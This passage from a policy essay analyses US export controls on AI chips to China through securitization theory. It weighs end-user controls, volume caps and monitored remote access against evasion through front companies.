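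Most civilian research groups have legal alternatives. They can buy weaker chips, or rent better ones abroad within the November rule's limit, which is far more than a medical imaging project needs. The restrictions therefore fall most heavily on commercial laboratories that want to train very large models. That is the intended result if the purpose is to limit the national total, but it is harder to defend if the target is military research.

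### Securitization

International relations scholars call it securitization when an issue moves out of ordinary politics because people come to treat it as a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that something valuable, such as a state, faces a threat to its survival. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts this claim and so tolerates measures that break the usual rules. The theory concerns what the security label allows people to do, whether or not the threat is real.

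In his opening statement at the December 2026 hearing, transcribed by Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott called national security the "one preeminent function of government" and said that losing the AI race was "not an option." Anyone who accepts this will find it hard to weigh the benefits of chip sales against the risks. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly urge readers to view AI "through a national security lens." They also compare AI chips to uranium, though they apply the comparison mainly to terrorists and small hostile states.

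The national security label has had practical effects, as when BIS issued the November rule without first taking public comment. Outsiders also have to take some of the evidence on trust. Allen, for example, writes that American intelligence agencies are "undoubtedly" aware of further, classified Chinese purchases, and he may well be right.

China says the real motive for the limits is commercial. An embassy spokesperson quoted in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, accuses the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The American Compass paper gives this charge some support, since it defends a complete ban on grounds of economic competitiveness as well as security. But companies that want to sell chips use security language too, as Huang did at the Senate hearing. Both sides have commercial interests,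 so a speaker's financial motive is little help in judging which policy is right.

A threat can also be real even when somebody profits from the response. Rita Floyd, who has studied when securitization is morally justified, asks whether the threat is real, whether the thing under threat deserves protection, and whether the response is proportionate. The procurement records make it reasonable to take Chinese military use of AI seriously, and few Americans would dispute that US security deserves protection. Proportionality is the hardest to show because BIS has never published an estimate of how much computing power the country-wide controls keep from the PLA.

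AI chip rules are still partly subject to ordinary politics. Nvidia has successfully lobbied against some restrictions, and President Trump has changed his mind about which chips China may buy. Because the rules are framed as security measures, they receive less public scrutiny, but lobbying and trade negotiations can still change them. BIS could allow more scrutiny by publishing its estimates of what each major rule costs and how it affects Chinese computing power. The 2018 export control law already calls for full consideration of the economic effects.

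### Narrower options

End-user controls would restrict only buyers with military ties and leave most civilian buyers alone. Violators can face large penalties. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment after the government added a customer to the Entity List, according to Miller & Chevalier.

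But a blacklisted buyer can use another name. Miller & Chevalier reports that the military university in the Cadence case bought through an alias, Central South CAD Center, and that Cadence kept supplying an associated organization after its own lawyers noticed the link. The ownership rule that BIS suspended in 2025 would have closed part of this gap. McGuire (2026) points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that companies can also sell AI chips without a license to Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, because the existing controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. End-user controls fit the goal of keeping technology from the military, but they depend on knowledge about buyers that BIS said in 2022 it lacked.

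Volume caps suit the goal of limiting a country's total computing power, but their effect depends on how high they are set. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Under a cap of 100,000, the imports would add only about 11% to Huawei's estimated output for the year.

The cap in the January 2026 rule grows with each product's American sales. A cap tied to China's own chip output would fit the goal better, though officials would need a reliable estimate of that output. A moderate cap could also reduce smuggling, because legal supply lowers the price smugglers can charge. However, such a cap would do almost nothing to keep the PLA from getting 2,000 chips.

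**Monitored remote access** would let Chinese companies rent advanced chips that stay outside China. The data center's operator could record who its customers were and cut them off in a crisis, which a seller cannot do once a chip is in China. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar because it cannot otherwise know how China uses computing power. Chatham House would add safeguards such as limits on the computing power available for training and controls on access to finished models.

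Such a system needs staff. BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier. Even with more staff, BIS would find a training run on 10,000 chips much more easily than a front company using sixteen chips to model radar signals. Shutting down a customer's account would also come too late if the customer had already trained a model, because it could copy that model to China.
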